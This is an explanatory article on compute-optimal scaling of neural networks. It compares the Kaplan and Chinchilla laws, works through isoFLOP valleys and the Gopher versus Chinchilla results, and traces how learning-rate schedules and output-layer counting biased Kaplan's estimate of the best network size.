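# When larger neural networks do worse than smaller ones on the same training budget

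## What does it mean for a larger network to lose to a smaller one on the same budget?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The usual measure of a network's size is its number of parameters, N, which ranges from under a thousand in some experiments to trillions in the largest language models.

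Larger networks can represent more complicated patterns and have generally given better results, but a large network sometimes ends up worse than a small one trained on the same budget. How surprising this is depends on what the budget holds equal: the amount of arithmetic, the amount of text, the hours on the same machine, or the stock of data that training can reuse. The formulas researchers use to predict training results give different answers in each case.

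### Loss, tokens, steps and the learning rate

Most of the measurements come from language models, networks that predict how a text continues. They work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. (In other fields a token can be, for example, a particle track in a physics detector.) For each position in a text, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent for the right token.

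Training loss is this average over the text that the network trains on, and test loss is the average over other text. A network may fit its training text closely and still predict new text badly, so comparisons use the test loss, and a larger network "loses" when its test loss is higher at the end of training. The distinction hardly matters if training passes only once over a very large body of text, because the network predicts each passage before learning from it. For this reason, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used the training loss as a stand-in for the test loss in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

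At each training step, the computer averages the error over a batch of tokens and updates all the parameters once. The number of steps, K, is the total number of tokens processed, D, divided by the number of tokens in a batch. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained most of their networks for 250,000 steps with batches of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 131 billion tokens per run.

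The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. If it is too low, training is slow. If it is too high, the updates overshoot and the loss oscillates or rises. Engineers vary the rate over the run, usually raising it at the start (warmup) and lowering it at the end (decay). Kaplan and colleagues raised it linearly over the first 3,000 steps and then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. Another common schedule holds the rate constant for most of the run. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) explains that warmup keeps the early updates numerically stable and the plateau allows a long stretch of steady progress. Each batch is only a sample of the training data, so its updates are noisy, and the decay at the end lets the parameters settle.

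No single learning rate is right for every run. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling networks for high-energy physics, maps the loss of a 6.7-million-parameter network across many learning rates and batch sizes. As the token budget grew from 40 million to 40 billion, the best learning rate at any given batch size fell, and the best combination of learning rate and batch size also changed. Comparing two networks at identical settings can heavily favour one of them.

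A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network, the number of tokens or the amount of computation. Researchers train many smaller networks, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to sizes that take too much computation to train repeatedly. The Kaplan law was fitted to networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. In that fit, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 when data are plentiful. The Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues, named after a model they built to test it, was fitted to more than 400 networks. Both laws are empirical, so they hold for networks trained in roughly the same way as the fitted ones but may not hold for others.

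### What a training run costs

Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. For a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction for one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and the run has D tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, who introduced the estimate, left out the tables that turn tokens into numbers and a part of the computation that depends on the length of the passages. Both are small for most networks of practical size.

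Suppose the budget C is 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which allows N × D = 10²⁰. A network with 1 billion parameters can then train on 100 billion tokens, while one with 10 billion parameters can train on only 10 billion. The larger network has more capacity but gets 1 token per parameter, compared with 100 for the smaller one.

### Four kinds of budget

When the budget is a fixed amount of compute, as in the example, both the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws allow a larger network to do worse than a smaller one. Both predict that the loss falls and then rises as the parameter count N increases. It falls at first because the smallest networks can't make full use of their text, and it rises later because larger networks train on too little text for their size. The two laws disagree about which N gives the lowest loss.

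The best-known case is Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models trained with about the same compute. Gopher, the earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly everything, including exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. The models also differed in their optimiser (the rule that turns errors into updates) and slightly in how they split text into tokens, so the match was not exact. The valley also appears at all nine compute budgets at which the team varied network size, which is stronger evidence than one pair of models.

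**Fixed tokens or steps.** Both networks train on the same amount of fresh text, and if they use the same batch size, they also take the same number of steps. The larger network gets more compute, ten times as much in the example. Both laws predict that it ends with the lower loss, whatever the number of tokens. The physics guide treats this result as unsurprising and the comparison at fixed compute as the interesting one.

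For example, in *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained networks of 47, 107 and 349 million parameters on Polish text from before 1919, using the same data, number of steps and random seed. Adding parameters lowered the loss about twice as much as a second pass over the text. So if a larger network does worse than a smaller one on the same number of tokens, the result departs from the scaling laws, and the cause is likely something the formulas leave out, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

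These laws have two qualifications. First, Kaplan and colleagues found that their fit was poor at small numbers of steps, because learning curves do not follow a power law that early in training. A larger network doing worse early in a run is therefore only weak evidence against the law. Second, the laws predict test loss, not performance on tasks. *EvoLM* (2025) compares networks of 1 and 4 billion parameters after further training on instructions and problem-solving. At equal compute, with 320 billion tokens for the smaller and 80 billion for the larger, the smaller did better, as one might expect. But with 80 billion tokens each, the two did about equally well, with the smaller slightly ahead. That looks like a violation of the law, though it may come from the further training or from the tasks.

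**Fixed wall-clock time.** When the budget is a number of hours, the comparison depends on how many tokens per second the hardware processes at each size. If speed falls in exact proportion to size, fixing the hours also fixes the compute. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports something close to this: training time grew almost linearly with size as long as the network fitted in the chips' memory, and a network of 1 billion parameters processed about 15 billion tokens a day on eight Nvidia A100 processors. At that rate, the smaller network in the example would need about a week for its 100 billion tokens, and the larger one, if it fitted in memory, would need about a week for its 10 billion.

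Liu (2026), in *Time is Not Compute*, trained networks on single consumer graphics cards for periods from five minutes to 24 hours. A network with 50 million parameters processed 428,000 tokens per second, while one with 519 million processed 36,000. After five minutes, the 50-million-parameter network had a lower held-out loss than one with 856 million parameters (1.133 against 1.854 bits per byte of text). After eight hours, the 519-million-parameter network performed best.

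On the card Liu used, a time limit seems to have disadvantaged large networks more than a compute limit would have. Between 50 and 519 million parameters, size grew about tenfold and speed fell twelvefold. The largest network, with about a billion parameters, fitted on the card only with a batch of one passage, and it ran some 85 times slower than a network a twentieth of its size. These speeds do not fit Liu's description of speed as falling with the 0.8th power of size. If it held, doubling a network's size would reduce the tokens it could process in a given time by a factor of only 1.74, and a time limit would disadvantage large networks less than a compute limit does.

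Running time depends on a network's shape as well as its size. Inbar and Sernau (2024), in *Time Matters*, timed a large number of transformers on Google's chips and found that the amount of data copied in memory predicted running time much better than the number of arithmetic operations did. Two networks with the same N can therefore process different amounts of text in the same time. Inbar and Sernau then put their estimate of the token count into a Chinchilla-type formula with refitted constants, and it predicted the final loss of networks trained for three hours about as well as the measured token counts did. This suggests that when a larger network loses on a fixed time budget, we can judge the result by working out how many tokens each network processed and then checking which network the scaling law favours at those token counts. The result departs from the law only if the law favours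 the larger network.

It also explains why short limits can mislead. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, found that going from six layers to eight raised the loss by 0.111 bits per byte in two-minute runs. The penalty was 0.057 at five minutes and 0.018 at ten. (The two-minute figure comes from a single set of runs without repeats.)

**Fixed unique data.** Sometimes there is less text than the compute budget could process, so training repeats it, and each pass is an epoch. With U unique tokens and R epochs, the total number of training tokens is D = R × U. The standard formulas don't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, so, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, they give the same prediction for a billion new tokens as for 100 million tokens repeated ten times. The runs used to fit the Chinchilla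 law all trained for less than one epoch.

Kaplan and colleagues did study limited data, but they stopped each run when its test loss stopped improving. Under that rule, they expected that "larger models should always perform better than smaller models". Their formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, of about 20 million tokens. It does not cover networks trained for a fixed number of epochs, which may continue past their lowest test loss.

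Larger networks reach their lowest loss after fewer passes through the same text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that on a fixed body of text, loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a network with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. At ten epochs, the larger network would be well past its best while the smaller one was still improving. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) accounts for this by adding a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty is steeper for larger networks and when there is less text, and it disappears with a single epoch. When a larger network does worse than a smaller one on repeated data, this neither confirms nor refutes the standard laws, because they don't cover repeated data.

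### How a large network falls short

A larger network can lose to a smaller one on the same budget because it is undertrained, mis-tuned or overfitting. An undertrained network has had too few tokens or steps for its size, and its loss is still falling when the budget runs out. A mis-tuned network has a learning rate, initialization or other setting that is wrong for its size, often because someone copied it from a smaller network. An overfitting network keeps fitting its training data better while its predictions on new data get worse.

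Under fixed compute, the scaling laws describe undertraining. When a larger network loses on the same amount of fresh text, the main suspect is mis-tuning, while overfitting occurs mostly when data is repeated. Real experiments mix these causes. Liu used one learning rate for every network size and tried alternatives at only two sizes, the larger with 201 million parameters. The 856-million-parameter network's deficit after five minutes may therefore come partly from its learning rate rather than from a shortage of text. The dataset also held only 48 million tokens, so by 12 hours the smallest network had gone over it more than 250 times and was overfitting, while the largest networks were still undertrained.

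Inverse scaling is a separate phenomenon, in which larger networks do worse on a particular task even after full training. A larger network may predict text better than a smaller one, with the lower test loss that scaling laws predict, and for that reason repeat a popular misconception more faithfully when asked about it. Because the most likely text is not always the right answer, a longer run or a better learning rate would probably not fix the problem.

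## What do the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws predict for a network too large for its compute?

For a fixed amount of compute, the Chinchilla law gives both the best network size and the price of overshooting it. The law is a sum of three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found the constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to their training runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a text continues. The capacity term, A/N^α, is the loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the loss from training on only D tokens. Both exponents, α and β, are near a third, so the two terms shrink slowly as N and D grow. With α = 0.35, halving the capacity term takes about seven times as many parameters.

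### The valley in the loss

Compute ties N and D together. Since C ≈ 6ND, a network with N parameters can train on D = C/6N tokens, and the loss becomes a function of size alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

At fixed compute, the capacity term falls and the data term rises as N grows, so the loss first falls and then rises. Researchers call this U-shaped curve an isoFLOP curve, after the floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to measure compute.

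At the bottom of the U, a slightly larger network gains exactly as much from capacity as it loses from having less text. Setting the derivative of L(N) to zero gives this balance:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Putting D = C/6N into the balance and solving for N gives the compute-optimal size:

N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best network size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget.

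Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for how the best network size grows with compute in three ways. Taking the lowest loss that any of their training curves reached at each level of compute gave 0.50. Fitting a parabola to loss against network size at each of nine compute budgets gave 0.49. Fitting their formula for loss gave 0.46.

The 0.46 came from a fitting error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 training runs from a published scatter plot. It excluded five outliers, refitted the formula to the other 240, and got an exponent of 0.51. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of its users confirmed. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a large network, although the team that fitted them had used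 20 for Chinchilla. The refit implies about 20.

### A worked example

The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Take the earlier budget of 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which allows N × D = 10²⁰. The formula then gives these losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Capacity term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 trillion | 0.80 | 0.09 | 2.70 |
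| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.36 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| 2.1 billion | 47 billion | 0.27 | 0.26 | 2.35 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.16 | 0.46 | 2.44 |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 0.07 | 1.06 | 2.95 |

The best size is about 2.1 billion parameters, with 22 training tokens per parameter. The 10-billion-parameter network has a higher loss than the 1-billion one, 2.44 against 2.37, as the law predicts. Its extra capacity lowers the loss by 0.20, but it trains on a tenth of the text, which raises the loss by 0.26.

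The 1-billion-parameter network does better at equal compute only because its smaller size lets it train on ten times as much text. If it trained on only 10 billion tokens, as the larger network does, its loss would be 2.63, higher than the larger network's.

A network above the best size can still do better than a smaller one that is below it. The 1-billion-parameter network is below the best size, so every larger network up to about 4.6 billion parameters has an equal or lower loss. The ranking also depends on the budget. With 2.2 times as much compute, the 10-billion-parameter network reaches the same loss as the 1-billion one, 2.32, and with more compute than that its loss is lower.

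The result for this pair also holds with the original constants, which give 2.36 and 2.44. The outer rows of the table are less reliable because they fall outside the range of the Chinchilla runs. Those runs covered 0.036 to 341 tokens per parameter, according to Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. The table's smallest network gets 10,000 and its largest gets 0.01.

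There is some evidence that the formula underestimates the loss of very oversized networks. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their refit all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, at a compute of around 10¹⁹ operations. Their losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of other networks with similar compute. At 0.036 tokens per parameter and that much compute, the refit predicts a loss only about 30 per cent above the lowest it predicts for that compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain these high losses. Too little text may not be the only cause, because a network that gets so few tokens also gets few training steps.

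### Where the Kaplan law puts the bottom

The Kaplan law also has a valley, but a different formula produces it. For a network that trains on plentiful text, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L = (N_c/N)^0.076 + (K_c/K_min)^0.76

where N_c is 8.8 × 10¹³ and K_c is about 2,100. K_min is the number of steps that the same training would take with very large batches. The formula has no floor, so the predicted loss would eventually reach zero, although Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to flatten before then.

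Suppose that two networks, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion, get the same compute and use the same very large batches, so that K_min is the number of steps. The smaller network then takes ten times as many steps. If it takes 30,000 steps and the larger one takes 3,000, the formula gives losses of 2.51 for the smaller and 2.76 for the larger. If they take 100,000 and 10,000 steps, the losses are 2.43 and 2.30, so the larger network does better. The part of the loss that depends on steps shrinks quickly as training goes on, while the part that depends on size shrinks very slowly as the network grows. Once a run is reasonably long, the formula therefore predicts a lower loss if further compute goes to more parameters rather than more steps.

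Kaplan and colleagues found that the best network size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. The exponents in their formula imply about 0.68 for size, which they considered a close match. With a hundred times more compute, the best network under the Kaplan law is about 29 times larger and is trained on 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law, which has an exponent of 0.50, both the network and the amount of text are ten times larger. Most of the disagreement comes from how Kaplan's team scheduled and tuned its runs and counted parameters.

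At modest budgets the two laws recommend similar sizes. For 10²¹ operations, the Kaplan law recommends 4.68 billion parameters and the first of the three Chinchilla estimates recommends 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues compared these recommendations by training networks of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same ratio of depth to width, the same batch size and the same peak learning rate. The smaller network finished with the lower loss, as the refitted formula predicts, but the predicted gap is less than 0.01, so this single pair is a weak test of the valley's shape.

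At the largest training budgets of the time, the two laws gave very different best sizes. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained with about 5.76 × 10²³ operations. The Kaplan law gives a best size of 4.68 billion parameters at 10²¹ operations, and extending it to Gopher's budget gives roughly 480 billion. The refitted Chinchilla law gives about 72 billion for the same budget. Gopher was too small by the Kaplan law and about four times the best size by the Chinchilla law.

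### Gopher against Chinchilla

In 2022, most of the largest language models followed the Kaplan law's advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, like Gopher, trained on 300 billion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts both at one to two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, had 20. DeepMind published these scores for Gopher and Chinchilla, in per cent:

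| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| 62 varied reasoning and language tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| High-school reading comprehension (RACE-h) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Factual questions, with 64 examples (Natural Questions) | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| Choosing how a scene continues (HellaSwag) | 79.2 | 80.8 |
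| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher in four of the 57 exam subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. But DeepMind also compared the two on 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and Chinchilla predicted the text better on all of them.

Model size and the amount of training text probably explain only part of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 7.16 and Gopher had 7.75, a difference in loss of about 0.08. The refitted law predicts losses of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a gap of about 0.03. With the original constants, the predicted gap is about 0.05. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the law predicts loss on the training mixture and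 not on Wikipedia.

Hoffmann and colleagues give several possible reasons for Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser, AdamW, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. Together, these two changes clearly improved a network of 680 million parameters. Chinchilla also trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, which makes it more likely that test passages appeared in its training data, so they put more weight on the exam questions and BIG-bench than on text prediction. With more text and batches half the size of Gopher's, Chinchilla also trained for about nine times as many steps.

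A still larger network, another team's Megatron-Turing NLG, gives a similar result. It had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, which by the 6ND estimate took about one and a half times Chinchilla's compute. It scored 76.6 on LAMBADA and 80.2 on HellaSwag, slightly below Chinchilla, and 82.0 on PIQA, slightly above. The two teams used different data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the refitted law also predicts that Chinchilla would do slightly better.

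Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that Gopher and Chinchilla were their only two comparable runs at large scale. They estimated that Gopher's 280 billion parameters would be the right number for a model trained with about 17 times Gopher's compute on 5.9 trillion tokens of text.

### How flat the bottom is

The isoFLOP curve is shallow near its minimum. In the worked example, any network with between about 0.9 and 4.9 billion parameters has a predicted loss within 1 per cent of the lowest. The predicted loss is 0.7 per cent above the minimum for a network twice the best size and 8 per cent above it for one ten times the best size.

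Loss also changes little near the best network size in experiments outside ordinary text. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) trained networks on written descriptions of molecules at compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ operations. The best size grew as C^0.69, which is nearer to Kaplan's exponent than to Chinchilla's. Yet networks trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla rule, stayed within 1 per cent of the lowest fitted loss at every budget. At the largest budget, the rule gives a network of about 290 million parameters, while the fitted optimum is about 700 million.

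A flat valley makes the choice of size matter less, but it also makes the best size harder to measure. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) fitted isoFLOP curves to models of particle jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. The curves were so flat, with no clear rise on the small-network side, that they did not determine the best size precisely. Fitting a parabola to each valley, as Hoffmann's team did, adds another difficulty, because the formula's curve is not a parabola and is steeper on one side whenever α and β differ. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) treats this asymmetry as one source of systematic bias in the method, along with sampling network sizes that are not centred on the minimum.

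A small difference in loss can represent a lot of compute, because the best achievable loss falls very slowly toward its floor as the budget grows. Under the refit, the gap above the floor shrinks as C^−0.18. With about a fifth less compute, a network of the best size could reach a loss within 1 per cent of the minimum for the full budget. In the worked example, the 10-billion-parameter network is 3.6 per cent above the minimum, but a well-sized network would match it with 44 per cent of the compute.

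### How firm the constants are

The growth exponent has held up well in later analyses. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the Chinchilla runs from the published figure and found an exponent of about 0.50, with a confidence interval about 0.045 wide. The original paper had reported an interval only 0.001 wide, which Epoch AI estimates would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sorted 323 runs into 18 groups by compute, found the model size with the lowest loss in each group, and concluded that the best size grows as C^0.52.

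Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested whether mistakes in the parameter counts could have produced the result. The sizes listed for the 50 Chinchilla networks differ from those that a standard formula gives from the networks' layers and widths, by 7.4 per cent on average and by up to 15.2 per cent. A slightly different formula reproduces 44 of the 50 listed sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the law to each of these three plausible sets of counts. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, falling by only 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute.

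They then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways:

- Multiplying every count by the same number changed A and shifted the best ratio, but left the growth exponent alone.
- Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to 40 million, moved α from 0.20 to 0.48. If β stays at 0.366, the best size would then grow anywhere from C^0.65 to C^0.43.
- Exaggerating or compressing the differences between small and large networks also changed α, and so changed how the best ratio moves with compute.
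- Random errors mainly widened the uncertainty, by about a factor of ten at the extreme.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on the Chinchilla law, and the evidence supports this for errors of the size they found. The larger distortions do change the growth exponent, but they are severe, since 40 million parameters is about the size of the smallest network. The study covers only one kind of error, and because it reuses the original runs, it can't test whether the law holds for other data, optimisers or learning rates.

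The individual constants are much less certain than the exponent. In the refit, B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, their fit was compatible with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

One reason is that different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, refitted the formula to four published sets of runs, including the Epoch AI reconstruction, and looked for every fit at least as good as the one the standard method returned. They then extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set. Depending on the set, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between fits by a factor of 14 to 146.

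A fitted law also depends on which training runs went into it. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, the capacity and data terms shrink together as the networks grow, and the fit can't separate them. Predicting an isoFLOP curve requires separating them, because the networks on the curve differ in tokens per parameter. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small networks to test this. Fits to runs with varied ratios predicted new runs better than fits to a few fixed ratios in 97.3 per cent of comparisons. The Chinchilla runs pass their test for a sufficient spread of ratios, but 13 of the 24 published designs they checked do not. Someone who uses a published law to judge whether a network is oversized should therefore check which runs it was fitted to.

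### Equal tokens

When two networks train on the same number of tokens, the Chinchilla formula always predicts a lower loss for the larger one, because the parameter count N appears only in the capacity term, which shrinks as N grows. The gap between two sizes is the same at every token count. By the refit, a network of 10 billion parameters has a loss 0.20 lower than one of 1 billion, whether both train on 10 billion tokens or on 10 trillion.

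The Kaplan formula for a limited dataset, on which training continues until the test loss stops improving, gives the same ranking:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here D is the size of the dataset, and α_N and α_D are about 0.076 and 0.095. A larger N shrinks the bracket and so lowers the loss, though by less when the dataset is small. A larger N always lowers the loss in the formula for plentiful text too.

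For the Chinchilla law, this follows from an assumption. Hoffmann and colleagues divided a trained network's excess loss into two pieces: how far the best possible network of that size is from a perfect predictor, and how far training ends up from that best network. They assumed that the second piece depends only on D, because theoretical results on how fast training converges usually do not involve the number of parameters, though it could well depend on the network's size too. They also adjusted the peak learning rate, from 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest networks to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest, and matched the length of the learning-rate schedule to each run. The formula therefore describes networks with reasonably suitable settings, and cannot represent a large network that trains badly because its settings are wrong.

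The refit also fails for very short runs. With fewer than about 3 million tokens, it predicts a loss above 10.4 for a network of any size, which is worse than guessing at random among Chinchilla's 32,000 possible tokens. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula that caps the loss. For a limited amount of data, the formula also includes a size beyond which more parameters raise the loss through overfitting.

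*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) replaces the data term with separate terms for batch size and number of steps, since two runs can divide the same number of tokens differently. N still has its own term, so the larger network still always has the lower predicted loss at equal batch size and equal steps.

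## Why did the Kaplan law recommend networks that were too large?

Kaplan and colleagues made two choices that biased their estimate of the best network size. They trained networks of very different sizes with almost the same settings, and they omitted one compute-heavy layer when counting each network's compute. Both choices made the estimate too small at small budgets, but the effect faded at larger ones. The best size therefore seemed to grow faster with compute than it does, and extending the trend to a very large budget gave a network that was too large.

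### A line that is too steep

On logarithmic axes, a law N* ∝ C^a is a straight line with slope a. Researchers fit the line to budgets small enough for them to test, so it is roughly right somewhere in the middle of their data. If the slope is too steep, the line gives values of N* that are too low at small budgets and too high at large ones, and the error grows with distance from the middle.

The Kaplan line has a slope of 0.73 and the refitted Chinchilla line a slope of 0.51. Using the sizes given in the previous section, the lines cross at about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, where both laws recommend about 800 million parameters. At a budget 10,000 times smaller than that, the Kaplan law recommends a network about seven times smaller than the Chinchilla law does. Gopher's budget was about 6,000 times larger than the crossing point, which is why the two recommendations for it differed so widely.

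Kaplan and colleagues first measured an even steeper slope, with an exponent of 0.88, using the same batch size for every run. They knew that this batch size was too large for many of the runs, so they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches, which lowered the exponent to 0.73. Without this adjustment, the fit would recommend nearly 4 trillion parameters for Chinchilla's budget.

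### One recipe for every size

Nearly every network in the Kaplan study trained for 250,000 steps with the same batch size, warmup and decay. A rule of thumb lowered the peak learning rate as networks got larger, from about 0.0013 at 1 million parameters to about 0.00035 at 1 billion, but did not adjust it for the length of training.

To compare networks at equal compute, the Kaplan team trained each network in one long run and read off the loss at the step where it had used up the budget, instead of training a separate run for each budget. This saves a lot of compute, but a network 2,000 steps into a 250,000-step run is less well trained than one whose whole run was planned to last 2,000 steps. Its learning rate is still warming up and has not begun to come down, and because the batches are so large, it has made few updates.

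Kaplan and colleagues had tested a range of learning rate schedules on a network of 3 million parameters. They concluded that the choice mattered little as long as the learning rate summed over training was high enough and the schedule had a warmup and a final decay. But those tests compared schedules at the end of training, while the compute comparisons used points long before the end. They also noted that a short run might do better with a higher learning rate, which they had not tried.

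### The explanation from the Chinchilla team

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, a cosine decay stretched over 130 billion tokens. They argued that the loss well before the end of this schedule is higher than a run with a schedule of the right length would reach, so short runs look worse than they are. At small budgets, this favors smaller networks, which can train on more tokens with the same compute. At large budgets, runs are longer and the bias is weaker. The estimated best size is therefore too small at low compute and grows too fast as compute increases.

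Hoffmann's team tested cosine schedules that were 1.1 to 5 times as long as the run. The loss was clearly higher when the schedule exceeded the run's length by more than 25 per cent. The best points on their own training curves were consistent with this, since all of them fell within the last 15 per cent of a run. These results show that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but the team did not test whether the mismatch also changes the exponent.

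They also pointed to the size of the networks. Most of theirs had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. They saw a slight bend in the relation between compute and lowest loss, so projections from very small networks differ from those from larger ones. The choice of text seems to matter less, since the same analysis gave exponents of 0.50 on a collection of web pages and 0.53 on a collection of computer code.

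### Correcting the recipe one fault at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then removed the suspected faults one after another. They trained networks of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two sets of web text. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens, and OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's data, has about 30 billion. For each of 12 compute budgets, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, they drew the isoFLOP curve and found its lowest point. They then fitted a power law to the network sizes at those points.

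Their networks have a more modern design than Kaplan's, so this is not an exact replica. They matched the batch size, the warmup and the decay in tokens, and covered a similar range of sizes and compute. The exponents came out as follows:

| Set-up | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 | Tokens per parameter at the best size (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's recipe and way of counting | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
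| Output layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each budget as well | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β2 tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

In each of the first four rows, the highest ratio is for the smallest budget and the lowest is for the largest. The lowest ratio barely changes from row to row, while the highest falls from 1,536 to 16, so the faults caused the most error at small budgets. In the second row, the best network at the smallest budget is about four times smaller than the tuned set-up gives, while at the largest budget it is only about 1.3 times larger. The recommendation for Gopher-sized budgets came from extending a line that was wrong at the small-budget end.

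**The output layer.** A language model has a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. At the input, the network looks up each token's row, which takes almost no compute. At the output, it multiplies its result by a table of the same shape to score every possible next token, which takes as much compute per parameter as any other layer. In Kaplan's networks, a single table probably did both jobs. The team left it out of both the parameter count N, because the loss then followed a cleaner trend across networks of different depths, and the compute.

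Kaplan's method leaves out the output layer's parameters when estimating compute, which hardly matters for large networks but matters a lot for very small ones. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, the output layer holds 8 per cent of the parameters in a 901-million-parameter network and 94 per cent in the smallest network. Kaplan's method counts the smallest network as having 0.33 million parameters, when the computation uses 5.17 million. At the lowest budget, that network would appear to have enough compute for 6.3 billion tokens, when it really has enough for 0.4 billion. Because very small networks appear to need far less compute than they do, they come out best at low budgets, which makes the best network size seem to grow faster with the budget. Counting the output layer lowered the exponent for that growth from 0.835 to 0.706.

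Kaplan's 3,000 warmup steps amount to 1.57 billion tokens. At the lowest budget, the smallest network finishes training after 0.4 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the warmup, and every larger network stops sooner. At somewhat larger budgets, a small enough network could get past the warmup and a larger one could not, so the small one did better even when it had too little capacity. Once the budget was large enough for the best networks to complete the warmup, the best number of tokens grew only slowly and nearly all extra compute went into size, which is why the exponent relating network size to compute was high. Kaplan's own plot shows the same pattern, with the best number of steps near or below 3,000 for many budgets.

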